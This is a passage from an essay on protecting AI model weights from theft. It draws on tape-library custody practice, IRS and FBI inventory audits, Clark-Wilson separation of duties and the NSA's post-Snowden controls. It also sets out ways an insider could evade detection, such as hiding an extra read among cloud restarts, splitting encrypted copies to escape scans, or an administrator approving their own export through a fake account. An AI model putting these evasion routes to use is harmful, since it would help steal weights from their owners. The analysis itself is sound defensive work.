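The Code also exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. It also means a developer has fewer weights to register whenever a stronger open model appears. The exemption fits less well when a closed model is weaker overall but unusually good at one dangerous task, because a developer that applies it broadly could drop the model from the registry while its weights are still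 worth stealing.

### Few systems, but more than one copy

A registry with few entries is easier to keep accurate, which is another reason to limit the number of systems that hold copies, as RAND's 2024 study advises. RAND's *Security Controls Related to Model Weights* similarly recommends secure servers over local devices. It also recommends a centralized inventory, but only of models in production. That inventory would omit checkpoints and research versions, which the Code's wording covers.

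The same list of controls recommends regular backups in secure locations. Backups reduce the risk of losing the weights, but the list includes theft among the threats they reduce, which is hard to understand, since each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

A rough calculation shows how the two recommendations conflict. Suppose that each year, every site holding a copy has a 5 percent chance of being robbed and a 2 percent chance of losing its copy, and that all these events are independent. A theft from any one site ends secrecy, but the developer loses the model only if every site loses its copy.

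| Places holding a copy | Chance of at least one theft | Chance of losing every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.0008% |

On these figures, a developer should keep only one backup. The first removes nearly all of the risk of loss, while a second would remove very little more and add about as much risk of theft as the first did.

The assumption of independence is optimistic, however, because one mistaken command, or one intruder with an administrator's password, could delete two copies on the same network. A second backup on disconnected drives protects against that, and drives in a safe are probably harder to steal from than a busy server. Tape centres similarly moved volumes to vaults that CA Technologies described as progressively more secure and less accessible. A backup that nobody normally reads also helps the registry, because any read of it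 is unusual.

The two recommendations are therefore compatible if "few" means a small, deliberately chosen number of copies. A registry becomes unreliable when an engineer makes a copy for a test and forgets about it.

### A registry for one model

In this example, a developer has one model with 2 TB of weights. The developer keeps a master copy and two backups, serves customers from three cloud regions and has lent a copy to an outside evaluator. The cloud regions use an 8-bit version that takes up 0.5 TB and has a different hash. The table gives only the first four characters of each hash.

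| Copy | Hash | Place | Who answers for it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | a41f | Main data centre | Weights custodian | Master |
| 02 | a41f | Second data centre | Weights custodian | Backup |
| 03 | a41f | Disconnected drives in an off-site safe | Head of security | Backup |
| 04 | 7c09 | Cloud region East | East region manager | Serving |
| 05 | 7c09 | Cloud region West | West region manager | Serving |
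| 06 | 7c09 | Cloud region Europe | Europe region manager | Serving |
| 07 | a41f | Evaluator's server | Evaluator's security lead | On loan until 30 April |

The registry shows where the copies are now. A separate log shows how each got there. These are the entries for copy 07, over a connection that carries 2 gigabits per second:

| Time | Event | Status of copy 07 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March, 10:05 | An engineer requests a copy for the evaluator | Requested |
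| 9 March, 15:30 | The head of security approves one transfer from copy 01, for 12 March only | Authorized |
| 12 March, 09:10 | The transfer program finds the approval and starts to read copy 01 | In transit |
| 12 March, 11:24 | The last of the 2 TB arrives | In transit |
| 12 March, 12:05 | The evaluator recomputes the hash, gets a match and signs for the copy | On loan until 30 April |

The approval serves the same purpose as the pull list. It lists the source, destination and day, and exists before the transfer program reads anything. The "in transit" status comes from DFSMSrmm, and the due date comes from BMC. The log also has a field for the approver, which neither tape record has. Unlike a tape library, the developer still has copy 01 after lending a copy out, so the entry for copy 01 doesn't change.

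Suppose that on 20 March an engineer with permission to read the weights copies them without requesting approval. The registry still lists seven copies, because only an approved request creates an entry. The eighth copy may appear in other records, depending on its source and destination.

If an engineer copies the weights from the master to a personal drive, the alert in the Code's second point should go off, because the drive is an unmanaged device. This is the easiest case to detect, provided the engineer cannot switch off the monitoring.

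*From the master to a research server.* Copying the weights to this server may not trigger an alert, because the company manages it. But the storage log shows two full reads of copy 01 in March, and the developer approved only one. A program that matches reads with approvals would find the mismatch within minutes. Without one, the mismatch would go unnoticed until someone checked the log.

The extra read is much harder to spot if the engineer reads the weights from a cloud region. Suppose each of the three regions runs 200 instances of the model (an instance is a group of machines that together run one copy) and restarts 40 of them a day. Each restart loads the weights from the region's stored copy, so there would be 120 legitimate reads a day, or 3,720 in March. The engineer's read would add one to that total.

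If someone copies the weights from the evaluator's server, the developer's own systems record nothing. Copy 07 is still on loan, its hash still matches, and the evaluator's security lead may honestly report that nothing is wrong. The developer depends on the evaluator's logs, just as a tape centre had no way to know whether a borrower had duplicated a reel.

The tape centres' method helps most in the cloud case. The centres approved each job and TMSPULL worked out which tapes it needed, so a manager did not have to approve each tape. A developer could likewise have the software that starts instances list each expected load, with its machine, copy and time. Of the 3,721 reads, only the engineer's would then have no matching entry. But an intruder who controlled that software could add an entry for the theft, and a thief who copied the weights from a running machine's memory would not need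 to read the stored copy.

### Should the registry list copies in memory?

The seven entries leave out most of the copies, because 600 instances across the three regions hold the weights in memory at any moment. It is unclear whether the Code requires a developer to register these copies. Its first point covers "stored" parameters, which suggests disks. But a later point in the same appendix describes weights in a machine's working memory as in "temporary storage", so the requirement could cover them too.

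Listing every instance separately would let an investigator identify exactly which machines held the model on a given day. The number of entries would be manageable. With 120 restarts a day, the registry would record 120 copies disappearing and 120 appearing, and CA 1 was already updating a record each time a job opened or closed a tape file. Deciding what counts as a copy is harder. If the 8-bit version is spread over eight chips, each chip holds about 63 GB of it, and no single chip can run the model. Registering chips would produce 4,800 entries for fragments. The instance is a better unit because it is the smallest group of chips that holds everything a thief needs.

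Registering by cluster, a group of machines under one manager, would cut the 600 entries to three. A region manager can also take responsibility for a cluster, but hardly for an instance that existed for five days. The weakness is that a copy can leave a cluster while the cluster's entry stays correct. If a technician takes a faulty server away for repair with the weights still on its disk, the entry for region West does not change.

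Tape software offers a precedent for combining the two. Control-M/Tape can send volumes to a vault by the box and records the box's identifier for each volume. Staff handle one box, but the catalogue still has an entry for every tape inside. CA 1 lets a centre set the number of slots in a vault and issues a warning when the number of tapes exceeds it.

A weight registry could work the same way. The cluster would have one entry, with a named manager and a limit of, say, 200 instances. Software would record each instance under that entry, and a 201st would trigger a warning. That is enough for copies in memory, because they vanish when the machine loses power. A copy on a serving machine's own disk survives a restart and can leave the building with the machine, so it should have its own registry number, and moving it should require prior approval.

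## Checking the record against the shelves

An accurate registry can be wrong a month later because an engineer forgets to make an entry or a clerk puts a tape back in the wrong slot. Tape centres looked for such errors by counting the tapes. The third premise of the comparison, that a count reveals a loss, depends on how accurate the record was before the count.

### Counting in both directions

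Reconciliation means comparing the record with the shelves in both directions and explaining each difference. A clerk looks on the shelves for the volume matching each serial in the catalogue, which reveals missing volumes. The clerk also looks in the catalogue for each volume on the shelves, which reveals volumes that nobody recorded.

Suppose the catalogue lists volumes 004415, 004416, 004418, 004419 and 004471. The rack holds 004415, 004416, 004417, 004418 and 005203.

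| Difference | Direction that finds it | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 004471 is in the catalogue but not on the rack | Record to shelf | Someone mistyped 004417 |
| 004417 is on the rack but not in the catalogue | Shelf to record | The same typing error |
| 004419 is in the catalogue but not on the rack | Record to shelf | Nobody can find it |
| 005203 is on the rack but not in the catalogue | Shelf to record | A programmer never registered a test tape |

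A clerk who compared only the totals would count five volumes in the catalogue and five on the shelves, and report no problem. A clerk who worked only from the catalogue would report two missing volumes when only one is missing. A catalogue entry can also lack a volume because the volume never existed, as with the two disks at Los Alamos.

GAO described good practice in a 2002 guide to physical counts, based on twelve sites run by seven companies. Ten sites used blind counts, in which the counter doesn't know how many items the record lists. A counter who knows the expected number may glance at the shelf and write that number down. Some sites shut the warehouse during a count, while others kept working but stopped staff from moving the items due for counting that day. Most sites also picked items from the floor and traced them back to the record.

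The sites typically recounted and looked into the difference before changing the record. This matters for custody because a clerk who deletes the entry for 004419 will get a perfect match at the next count.

### The tax service's tapes in 1977

By the mid-1970s the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had sensible rules for its tapes. It required a yearly inventory, restricted entry to its tape libraries and allowed no tape to leave without a charge-out. One reel could hold data on about 5,000 taxpayers. Elmer Staats, who headed GAO as comptroller general, sent Congress a report on how well the IRS followed its rules. Staats (1977), in *IRS' Security Program Requires Improvements to Protect Confidentiality of Income Tax Information*, gave these results for five computer sites:

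| Site | Charge-out | The site's own count | The auditors' checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas City service centre | 65 tapes outside the library without a charge-out on one day | 738 tapes missing in April 1976, 80 of them still missing on 21 May | |
| Ogden service centre | Programmers took tapes without charging them out | 44 tapes missing in January 1976, all found by April | Two disks missing, and still missing 13 weeks later; the site had not counted disks |
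| Detroit data centre | 9 of 10 sensitive tapes in the computer room lacked a proper charge-out | Partial count in 1975; the site did not keep the results | 27 of 301 tapes not located |
| National Computer Center | Librarians kept no record of removals | 33 tapes missing in May 1975 | The records did not give tape locations |
| National office computer facility | No charge-out for tapes going to the computer room | About 16 tapes missing, from an official's memory | 8 of 50 recorded locations wrong; staff then found 4 of the 8 tapes |

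Nearly everyone allowed into the computer rooms could also enter the tape libraries. An official at Ogden said only librarians should have access, but the centre let programmers fetch their own tapes. In Kansas City, the librarian could not see who came and went. At the national office, analysts and the computer maker's engineers had offices on the far side of the library, so they walked through it throughout the day.

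Within weeks of the Kansas City count, staff had accounted for 658 of the 738 missing tapes, or 89 percent, so most of the apparent loss was misplaced tapes or bad records. This made the count a poor way to detect theft. A stolen reel would have been one of 738 in April and one of 80 in late May, and nobody would have had a particular reason to think it was stolen. The missing charge-outs made theft even harder to detect, because an empty slot might only mean that the tape was on a drive in the next room.

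Detroit's list still included tapes the centre had disposed of, so some of the 27 may have been disposed of rather than lost. It also left out tapes of test data, so a search that started from the list could not have shown that one of those was missing. At the National Computer Center, finding a single tape could mean searching the whole building.

None of these figures shows that anyone stole a tape. The IRS commissioner thought the small number of known losses had led managers to believe security was not a major problem. In fiscal 1976 the IRS investigated 182 allegations of unauthorized disclosure, through tapes or any other route, and identified who was responsible in 43. Staats replied that the low number did not come from a lack of opportunity. He was right to discount it, since a centre that doesn't know which tapes it has is unlikely to notice a theft.

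### Two exceptions the tax service wanted

The IRS agreed to count its tapes and disks twice a year. It also agreed that libraries should restrict access and keep proper charge-out records, but it wanted to allow exceptions. It said operators might need a tape on weekends when no librarian was on duty, for example to rerun a failed job.

Staats accepted that this would happen but still wanted the record kept, warning that "any exception will compromise security". He suggested a written reason for each visit, approval by the head of the computer branch, a supervisor as witness and the usual charge-out entry. The written reason and the charge-out entry are easy to defend, because an operator alone on a Sunday night can always fill in a form but may not be able to reach the branch head or a supervisor.

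The second dispute concerned the national office facility, which mostly ran tests. GAO wanted the facility's librarians to record which tapes each job used and who had them. The IRS refused. The facility ran about 1,000 tests a day, each with several reels, and the IRS said keeping such records would be prohibitively expensive for the degree of risk.

GAO replied that the tests sometimes used real tax data and that the facility also ran production work for the National Computer Center. Test tapes were also valuable because of the labour that went into them. GAO considered the high volume of activity a reason for control. If the IRS would not keep these records, it should find another way to account for the tapes and detect unauthorized use.

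At three reels per test and 30 seconds per entry, making 3,000 entries a day would take 25 hours, the work of about three clerks. That is a real expense, but an agency with 86,000 employees could afford it. On each job request, programmers already wrote their names and the serial numbers of the tapes they wanted. The facility could have built most of the record by keeping those forms, but it would also have needed to check the names, which it did not do.

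An AI developer could make the same argument about its research servers, where engineers load checkpoints all day for experiments. Cost is a much weaker objection there because software can write the entries. The point about real data is stronger, since a research checkpoint may be as capable as the released model but have fewer safeguards.

### Counts in 1997, 1998 and 2023

Twenty years later the IRS was still missing tapes. GAO's *IRS Systems Security* (1997) reported that five facilities could not account for about 6,400 tapes, cartridges and other units of magnetic storage, which could have contained taxpayer data. One facility was missing 5,946 of them, almost as many tapes as CERN's whole library held in 1974, while another was missing 41. No facility was near the average of 1,280, so an auditor who visited only one or two could have greatly overestimated or underestimated the agency's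 losses.

The auditors returned to the five facilities and added a sixth. According to GAO's *IRS Systems Security* (1998), 397 tapes were now missing. Non-librarians could still enter tape libraries without a business need, as in 1977. The IRS had fixed or reduced 63 percent of the weaknesses from the earlier review overall, and between 42 and 80 percent at individual facilities.

Some of the fall from 6,400 to 397 was probably real improvement, but the totals don't show how much. A site can shorten its list of missing tapes by finding them, correcting wrong entries or writing the tapes off. The first figure also covered all magnetic media, while the second was for tapes.

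The service did no better with microfilm. GAO criticized it in 1977 for not taking periodic inventories of its film. In 2023 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reported in *Sensitive Business and Individual Tax Account Information Stored on Microfilm* that the three centres holding the film were not doing their required annual inventories, and that managers could not say when they had last done one.

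The microfilm audit found mismatches between the records and the stock in both directions. The contractor that made the cartridges had sent the IRS lists of what it shipped. Working from those lists, the inspectors could not account for more than 8,500 cartridges sent to Kansas City. They also saw boxes stacked against the walls there, some full and some empty, that did not appear in the centre's inventory.

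When the IRS closed its centre in Fresno, it moved the microfilm to Kansas City. Staff there knew that the cartridges for 2010 had not arrived, but their inventory showed nothing missing from Fresno. It could not have revealed the gap, because a list that the receiver makes from the boxes that arrive will always match those boxes. The check also needs the sender's list. Similarly, a developer should compare its registry of model weights with records someone else keeps, such as a cloud company's storage bills.

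Staff also missed evidence from requests for information on the film, each of which checked the record against the shelf without a separate count. Between April and September 2022, other IRS offices made 2,404 such requests, and the centres could supply the information for 1,094. Some of the failed requests had gone to the wrong place or concerned damaged film, but in some cases staff could not find the cartridge. TIGTA found that nobody had investigated why requests failed.

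### Drives that nobody counted

An organization can also deliberately leave things out of its inventory. In October 2023, the Justice Department's inspector general visited the central facility where the FBI destroys old computers and storage devices. *Notification of Concerns Identified in the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Inventory Management* (Horowitz, 2024) describes how the bureau labeled and tracked each computer by its case. Once someone took the hard drive out, the drive had no inventory entry of its own. Staff put such drives in large boxes marked "non-accountable".

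Field offices did not always state how many drives they were sending, so the facility could not check that all of them had arrived. If a computer arrived without its drive, staff processed it anyway and did not ask where the drive was. One box had torn wrapping and contained drives marked Secret. Its label was dated January 2022, so it had been waiting for 21 months. The supervisor and a contractor confirmed that they would not know if someone took drives from the boxes. The facility's access list had 395 people, including 63 contractors from at least 17 companies.

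According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Media Destruction Services Contract* (2025), the intake team checked arriving items against the FBI's asset system, then sorted them into accountable and non-accountable items. The FBI expected to process about 15,000 disk drives a year. Even if every computer case had matched its record, the check would have provided no information about the loose drives, which held the data.

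The FBI accepted the inspector general's recommendations and said it would have offices record the serial number of each extracted drive before shipping the drive. An auditor who checks the European registry of devices and locations could likewise find every listed server in place without learning anything about the weights stored on it.

### What a sample can find

GAO did not have to check every tape at the national office to learn that the location list was unreliable. It picked 50 at random and found 8 errors. If a share *p* of the records is wrong, one random check misses the errors with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* checks miss them with probability of about (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one error is

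1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 16 percent, the chance of seeing no errors in 50 checks is 0.84^50, or about 1 in 6,000. The next table applies the formula to a library of 10,000 tapes.

| Wrong records | Chance of finding at least one in 50 checks | In 100 checks | In 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 (16%) | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 (1%) | 39% | 63% | 95% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 5% | 10% | 26% |
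| 1 (0.01%) | 0.5% | 1% | 3% |

The bottom row is the relevant one for theft. The chance that a check includes one particular missing reel equals the share of the library that the auditor checks, so a check of 100 tapes, a 1 percent sample, has a 1 percent chance of including it. The size of the library hardly matters when errors are widespread, and 50 checks work about as well on 50,000 tapes as on 5,000.

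Samples also give only a rough estimate of a record's error rate. Eight errors in 50 are consistent with a true error rate from about 7 to 29 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. An auditor who checks 300 tapes and finds no errors can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the records are wrong, but dozens of tapes could still be missing from a library of 10,000. A payroll department could accept that uncertainty, but a developer could not accept it for copies of its most capable model.

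Repeated random sampling is a slow way to find a particular missing reel. An auditor who draws a fresh 1 percent sample every week has a 41 percent chance of having checked that reel after a year, and 63 percent after 100 weeks. A rotating count that covers a different 1 percent each week takes the same work and is certain to reach the reel by week 100. GAO found companies using such cycle counts, with software that kept an uncounted item on the list until someone counted it. The order should be unpredictable, or a person who has borrowed a reel can return it just before it is counted.

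A sample drawn from the catalogue also cannot include an unregistered volume, however large it is, so the auditor has to draw a second sample from the shelves. Sampling is a good way to find recurring problems, such as ignored charge-outs, outdated locations or a whole class of unregistered tapes, but someone has to count everything to find a single stolen reel or forgotten copy.

### Counting weight files

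With weights, the check from shelf to record becomes the more important one because it finds copies that the registry doesn't list. An engineer may have forgotten such a copy, or an intruder may be preparing to take it. In the check from record to shelf, a program recomputes the hash of the copy at each registered location to find copies that someone has deleted or a disk fault has damaged. This is useful, but those losses are rarely serious as long as other copies exist.

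To find extra copies, a developer can scan its storage for files that look like weights and are not in the registry:

1. The developer lists all its storage from purchase records and cloud bills. If the scan visited only the places in the registry, it would never find an unregistered one.
2. A program lists the files in each place and adds up their sizes by folder, since developers often split one model's weights across many files.
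3. The program reads the start of each large file. In safetensors, a common format for weights, the file begins with a list of the blocks of weights inside and their dimensions. Fine-tuning usually leaves these dimensions unchanged, so the program can recognise an altered copy even though its hash is new.
4. The program hashes the likely files and looks for a registry entry with the same hash and the same place.
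5. A person explains whatever is left, before anyone deletes a file or adds an entry.

Steps 1 and 4 make this a blind count, as the program searches first and sees the registry only afterwards.

In the earlier example with seven registered copies, an engineer copied the master to a research server without approval. The scan would find a 2 TB folder there with the hash a41f and no entry for that server. If the scan ran weekly, the extra copy could go undetected for up to a week, and the scan would miss it if the engineer deleted it sooner.

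A full count is also much more practical for files than for tapes, so a developer has little reason to rely on samples for storage that a scan can reach. Listing names and sizes is quick, but hashing takes longer because the program has to read every byte. At 2 GB per second, one machine needs about 17 minutes for a 2 TB model and nearly six days for a petabyte (1,000 TB), but 100 machines could read the petabyte in less than an hour and a half.

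Explaining the results is the hard part, because researchers download many public models and the program flags those as weights too. It can discard exact copies by comparing them with published hashes, but it will still flag public models that researchers have fine-tuned. Files also move during a scan, so a copy moving between servers may show up twice or not at all. The developer can avoid this by taking a snapshot of all its storage at one moment, or it can check discrepancies against the transfer log, much as warehouses traced recent movements of stock.

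Some companies in GAO's guide don't research small discrepancies, in certain cases those of up to 5 percent. That makes sense for cheap parts, but a developer should explain every unregistered copy of a model worth stealing. If it lets hundreds of unexplained files accumulate, it will be in the same position as Kansas City with its 738 tapes.

### Where a scan cannot reach

Encryption hides a file's contents, including the list of blocks at the start. The EU's Code of Practice, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls on developers to encrypt stored weights as appropriate, so the scan may not be able to read even legitimate copies without the keys. Giving one program the keys to every copy would make it an attractive target for thieves. Without keys, the scan can still flag a 2 TB encrypted folder that nobody claims, but it would probably miss the same data split into a thousand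 2 GB pieces and scattered among other encrypted files.

Someone has to count disconnected drives by hand. In the earlier example, copy 03 was on drives in an off-site safe, so someone has to open the safe and compare the serial numbers with the registry. Confirming that the drives still hold the weights also requires connecting them and checking the hash. Tape libraries took inventory in almost the same way. The FBI's experience suggests labeling the drive itself instead of its case.

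Machines that belong to other companies are harder to check. A developer can scan the storage it rents from a cloud company, but not the cloud company's own backups or an outside evaluator's server. Businesses with stock in other people's warehouses have the same difficulty. GAO found that these businesses counted the stock themselves, sent someone to watch the count, or got written confirmation from the warehouse. Written confirmation is the cheapest method but the weakest for weights, since an honest evaluator may not know of a theft.

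The developer cannot scan a thief's computer, and checking the registry against storage finds nothing wrong because the original files are still there. The third premise therefore holds for a deleted copy and for a stray copy on storage the developer can search, but not for a copy that has already left the developer's systems.

The Code calls for a registry but doesn't mention any scan or reconciliation. It also calls for regular inspections of data centres for unauthorized people and devices, which would cover part of the check from shelf to record. It says developers should review at least every six months which people and programs may access the weights. It sets no interval for checking the registry, although the IRS accepted a six-month interval for its tapes in 1977.

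Another of the Code's deadlines makes slow reconciliation risky. A developer that signs the Code must normally send regulators a first report on a serious breach, including theft of weights, within five days of learning, or suspecting "with reasonable likelihood", that its model was involved. A developer that finds an unregistered copy on a server open to outsiders therefore can't spend weeks looking for an innocent explanation, the way Kansas City did with its tapes. It needs to decide in advance how long a copy may stay unexplained before the security team treats it as a possible theft.

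## Separating the people who hold, use and approve

A count compares the shelves with the catalogue, so it cannot detect a theft by someone who can edit the catalogue. Suppose the librarian takes volume 004417 home and records it as destroyed. The shelves and the catalogue will agree at every later count. An operator cannot do the same under the fourth premise, that the record keeper is not the user, because the operator cannot edit the catalogue. The premise does not protect against the librarian, and it does not hold when one person does both jobs.

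### Four jobs in a tape centre

Large computer centres traditionally divided the work among four roles: programmers, who wrote and changed the programs; a scheduler, who decided which jobs would run and when, and therefore what went on the pull list; a librarian; and operators. A programmer who wanted the payroll to pay a friend twice would need the scheduler to list the run, the librarian to issue the payroll master tape and an operator to run the altered program. They might all help without realizing it, but each would have a chance to notice.

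Someone with two of the jobs has fewer people to deceive:

| Jobs one person holds | What that person could do |
|---|---|
| Programmer and operator | Run an altered payroll program at night, then put the approved version back |
| Programmer and librarian | Take out the live pay master for a private program and record it as a test tape |
| Programmer and scheduler | Put an unapproved program on the night's schedule, where the operator would take it for an ordinary job |
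| Operator and librarian | Copy a reel on the night shift without making a charge-out |
| Operator and scheduler | Schedule a second run of a job that prints cheques, run it and delete the entry |
| Librarian and scheduler | Add a volume to the pull list so that its removal looks authorized, then keep it |

A centre too small for four people had to combine some of these roles. Giving the schedule to the operator was probably the least harmful choice, because the librarian's record would still show the tapes going out twice. Letting a programmer operate the machine was the worst, because the programmer could change the data without removing a tape, and a count of the tapes would not reveal the change.

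According to Broadcom's *Overview of Tasks*, a librarian with the right authorizations in one tape package can label new volumes, check tapes out and in, change who owns a saved volume, and edit the catalogue. Someone with all of these powers could take a reel home, label a blank tape with the missing serial and put it in the empty slot. The blank would pass a count and even a label check, and the theft would show only when a job tried to read the data. Because the commands depend on authorizations, a centre could let the librarian check tapes out but have someone else label them.

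### A fraud by someone with nearly every job

*Computercriminaliteit* (van Dijk, 1984), by an accountant who specialized in auditing computer systems, describes a fraud at a medium-sized company. The computer manager's right-hand man had unlimited access to a system he had written himself. He also supervised its daily running, carried out many of the checks that were the responsibility of the departments using it, and sometimes stood in as operator.

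When it suited him, he loaded a fraudulent program in place of the real one. He could then enter false data, delete real transactions, adjust the control accounts that should have exposed the difference, and intercept the printouts. The computer issued large payment orders to him and his accomplices. All the controls appeared to work, and the company caught him only after the tax authorities asked about his income.

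His access to the program would have been much less useful if someone else had checked the control accounts. But dividing a task between two people does not help if both want to steal. Van Dijk also described a bank where the executive in charge of data processing and an operator worked together to move money out of dormant accounts.

According to the article, approval should come after someone has checked that a batch of transactions is complete. If it comes earlier, a fraudster can replace approved transactions with false ones before the computer processes them. The same could happen with model weights if a manager approves a transfer to an outside evaluator and an engineer then changes the destination. The approval should therefore name the file's hash, the source and the destination, and should lapse if any of them changes.

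### Clark and Wilson's rules

In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, who worked on information security at the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, published a formal version of these business practices. *Commercial Security* summarizes the central idea, separation of function, as a ban on any one person carrying out certain functions or sequences of functions alone. Simplified, Clark and Wilson's rules are:

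1. Users can change protected data only through certified procedures, which are programs that someone has checked and found to keep the data valid.
2. The system keeps a list of permitted combinations of user, procedure and data, and refuses everything else.
3. Someone certifies that the list keeps incompatible duties apart.
4. Every procedure writes enough to a log for an auditor to reconstruct what happened, and nobody can overwrite the log.
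5. Only a person with authority to certify a procedure can change who may use it and on which data. That person may not run it.

An entry in the list might read (Jones, RUN-PAYROLL, pay master). Jones, an operator, can run the payroll but cannot open the pay master in an editor. The programmer who wrote RUN-PAYROLL has no entry for the live data. The head of the pay office, who tested and certified the program, cannot run it either.

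These rules would have stopped the man in the Dutch case as long as he could not get around the system that enforced them, which is hard to ensure. Van Dijk warned about utility programs such as Superzap, which let an operator alter a program while it ran and undo the change afterwards without leaving a trace. Large centres needed these utilities to repair failed jobs, so he advised keeping them out of the ordinary program library and never letting anyone use them unsupervised. An administrator with full control of a server can make and hide changes in the same way today.

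The rules were also designed for a different purpose. *Commercial Security* notes that Clark and Wilson thought accurate data mattered more than secret data for most businesses. Their rules therefore govern changes to data. Copying a weight file doesn't change it, so a developer that applied the rules literally would protect its registry of copies but not the weights.

The fix is to apply the same rules to reading. An entry such as (Lee, START-INSTANCE, copy 04) would let an engineer start the model in a cloud region without handling the file. Only a transfer program could read the file to send it elsewhere, and only with approval.

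### Fewer people, divided jobs or a second signature

Separation of duties is easy to confuse with two other controls. The first is *least privilege*, which means giving each person only the access the job requires. A researcher who studies a model's answers needs to send it questions but not to read its weights. Least privilege reduces the number of people who could steal the weights, but anyone who still has access can act alone.

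Two-party authorization allows both people to have the same job, so two engineers could keep approving each other's exports. Separation of duties prevents this by barring anyone who can request an export from approving one, even if someone else agrees.

Sella Nevo gives an example of 50 employees with full access, each with a 98 percent chance of staying honest. This example can show how much protection each control adds. In the table, each person's honesty is independent of the others', and a theft happens whenever the company employs enough dishonest people in the right jobs.

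| Who can export the weights | Dishonest people a theft needs | Chance that the company has them |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 50 people, alone | One | 64% |
| Any two of 50 people | Two | 26% |
| One of 45 requesters with one of 5 approvers | One in each group | 6% |
| Any two of 10 people | Two | 1.6% |
| One of 8 requesters with one of 2 approvers | One in each group | 0.6% |

Requiring a second signature helps much less than one might expect when 50 people can give it. Cutting the group to ten helps more than dividing the 50 into requesters and approvers, and a company can do both.

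The figures are based on the pessimistic assumption that dishonest colleagues always find each other, although a foreign intelligence service that recruited both could introduce them. They also depend on the optimistic assumption that an honest approver never makes a mistake. If approvers accept one improper request in ten because they are busy and trust their colleagues, a dishonest engineer who tries seven times has a 52 percent chance of success, unless somebody investigates the refusals.

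### The backups at ICI

Separation also has to cover the spare copies. In January 1977 the Dutch trade magazine Computable reported that an employee of the chemical company ICI had gone into the computer department at its Rotterdam site one weekend and taken tapes holding vital financial information, in order to extort more than a million, presumably guilders. Backup copies should have protected the company against this threat, but the employee had taken those too.

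The magazine did not explain how one person could reach both sets. Storing a second set elsewhere protects against fire, but it protects against an insider only if different people control the two places.

The ICI theft harmed the company by depriving it of its data. A thief who wants to run a model needs only one copy of the weights, so dividing control of the backups does not prevent that theft. It does prevent one administrator from deleting every copy, or threatening to. In the earlier example of a developer with seven registered copies, one weights custodian is responsible for both the master and the backup in the second data centre, so it is worth keeping the disconnected drives in the safe under the head of security's control.

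### Two-person rules at the NSA

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, tried to introduce such controls across a large organization in a hurry. Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from its systems. After the breach became public in June 2013, the agency drew up 40 measures called Secure-the-Net, and two years later it told Congress it had completed 34 of them.

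In August 2016 the Department of Defense Inspector General reported on seven of the 40, which the auditors had chosen because they considered them especially important:

| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Divide administrators into tiers with different access | Effective |
| Count the system administrators and remove access they did not need | Effective |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly in place |
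| Require two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly in place |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of data transfer agents | Not effective |
| Monitor what privileged users do | Not effective |

Privileged users have more access than ordinary work requires. The agency allows data transfer agents to move data on and off its systems with removable media, so they are the closest equivalent to someone who can carry a tape out of the library.

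The auditors visited four sites and found server racks and other sensitive equipment unlocked at three of them, in Texas, Utah and North Carolina. The agency also had no guidance on managing the keys. A two-person rule at the door achieves much less when the racks inside are unlocked, because either person can open one while the other is looking elsewhere. The auditors did not pick the sites at random, so three out of four is not an estimate for the whole agency. They did find that staff followed consistent processes for authorizing entry.

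The attempts to reduce the number of people with access failed because the agency had no reliable list of who had it. It had tracked privileged users in a spreadsheet that it no longer had by the time of the audit, and its list of data transfer agents had become corrupted in the months before the breach. In the summer of 2013 it revoked some users' privileged access and made them reapply. The agency reported the result as a reduction, but the auditors thought it should have been the starting point for one. The number of privileged users then rose steadily.

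In early 2014, the agency made all data transfer agents apply for the role. It compared the number of applications with an earlier estimate that it admitted it could not support, then declared the measure complete. The number of approved agents grew over the following year. The published audit blacks out the counts, so outsiders cannot tell how large either group was.

NSA officials told the auditors that they had been more concerned with acting than with assessing particular risks. The agency defended this as a response to an emergency and said nobody could eliminate insider risk. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) quotes the agency describing its computer systems as among the most complicated in the world. These are fair points about the summer of 2013, but a weaker excuse for calling unfinished measures complete in 2015.

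Eight years after the breach, the NSA inspector general's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021) still listed poorly implemented two-person controls in data centres and equipment rooms among the significant inspection findings that remained open.

An AI developer has fewer buildings and administrators than the NSA, which should make a two-person rule easier to run. But the NSA also had security clearances and a very public reason to take insider threats seriously. A developer's statement that it has such a rule is therefore only modest evidence that the rule works. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it uses two-party authorization for its weights. That report would be more informative if it included how many people can make requests, how many can approve them, and how often approvers refuse.

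### Who does the tape jobs at an AI developer

The four jobs still exist at an AI developer, but they no longer correspond to four groups of people.

| Tape job | Who does it for model weights |
|---|---|
| Programmer | Researchers, who write the code for training and experiments |
| Operator | Infrastructure engineers, who run the machines; researchers, who start their own jobs; AI agents acting for either |
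| Librarian | Infrastructure engineers, who manage storage; the cloud company, which has the physical disks |
| Scheduler | Software that assigns jobs to machines, and the engineers who configure it |

The security team approves exports and decides who has access, as Clark and Wilson's certifier does. No role in the list exactly matches the security team's.

Researchers routinely work as both programmer and operator, the two jobs that tape centres had most reason to separate. A researcher may change a training program in the morning and run it on a checkpoint that afternoon. Requiring a separate operator to start every experiment would slow research badly, and the operator would rarely understand the code well enough to object. A better option is to let researchers run what they like inside a service that loads the weights for them and returns only results. They would still do both jobs but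 would have none of the librarian's powers.

Infrastructure engineers are harder to restrict. Suppose one administrator controls the developer's storage, its user accounts and the software that handles transfers. In the example with seven copies, that person could add an eighth like this:

1. The administrator creates an account in the name of a plausible new colleague and makes it an approver.
2. From their own account, they request a transfer of copy 01 to a server they control.
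3. They log in as the colleague and approve it.
4. The transfer program finds a valid approval and sends the weights.
5. The administrator deletes the colleague's account.

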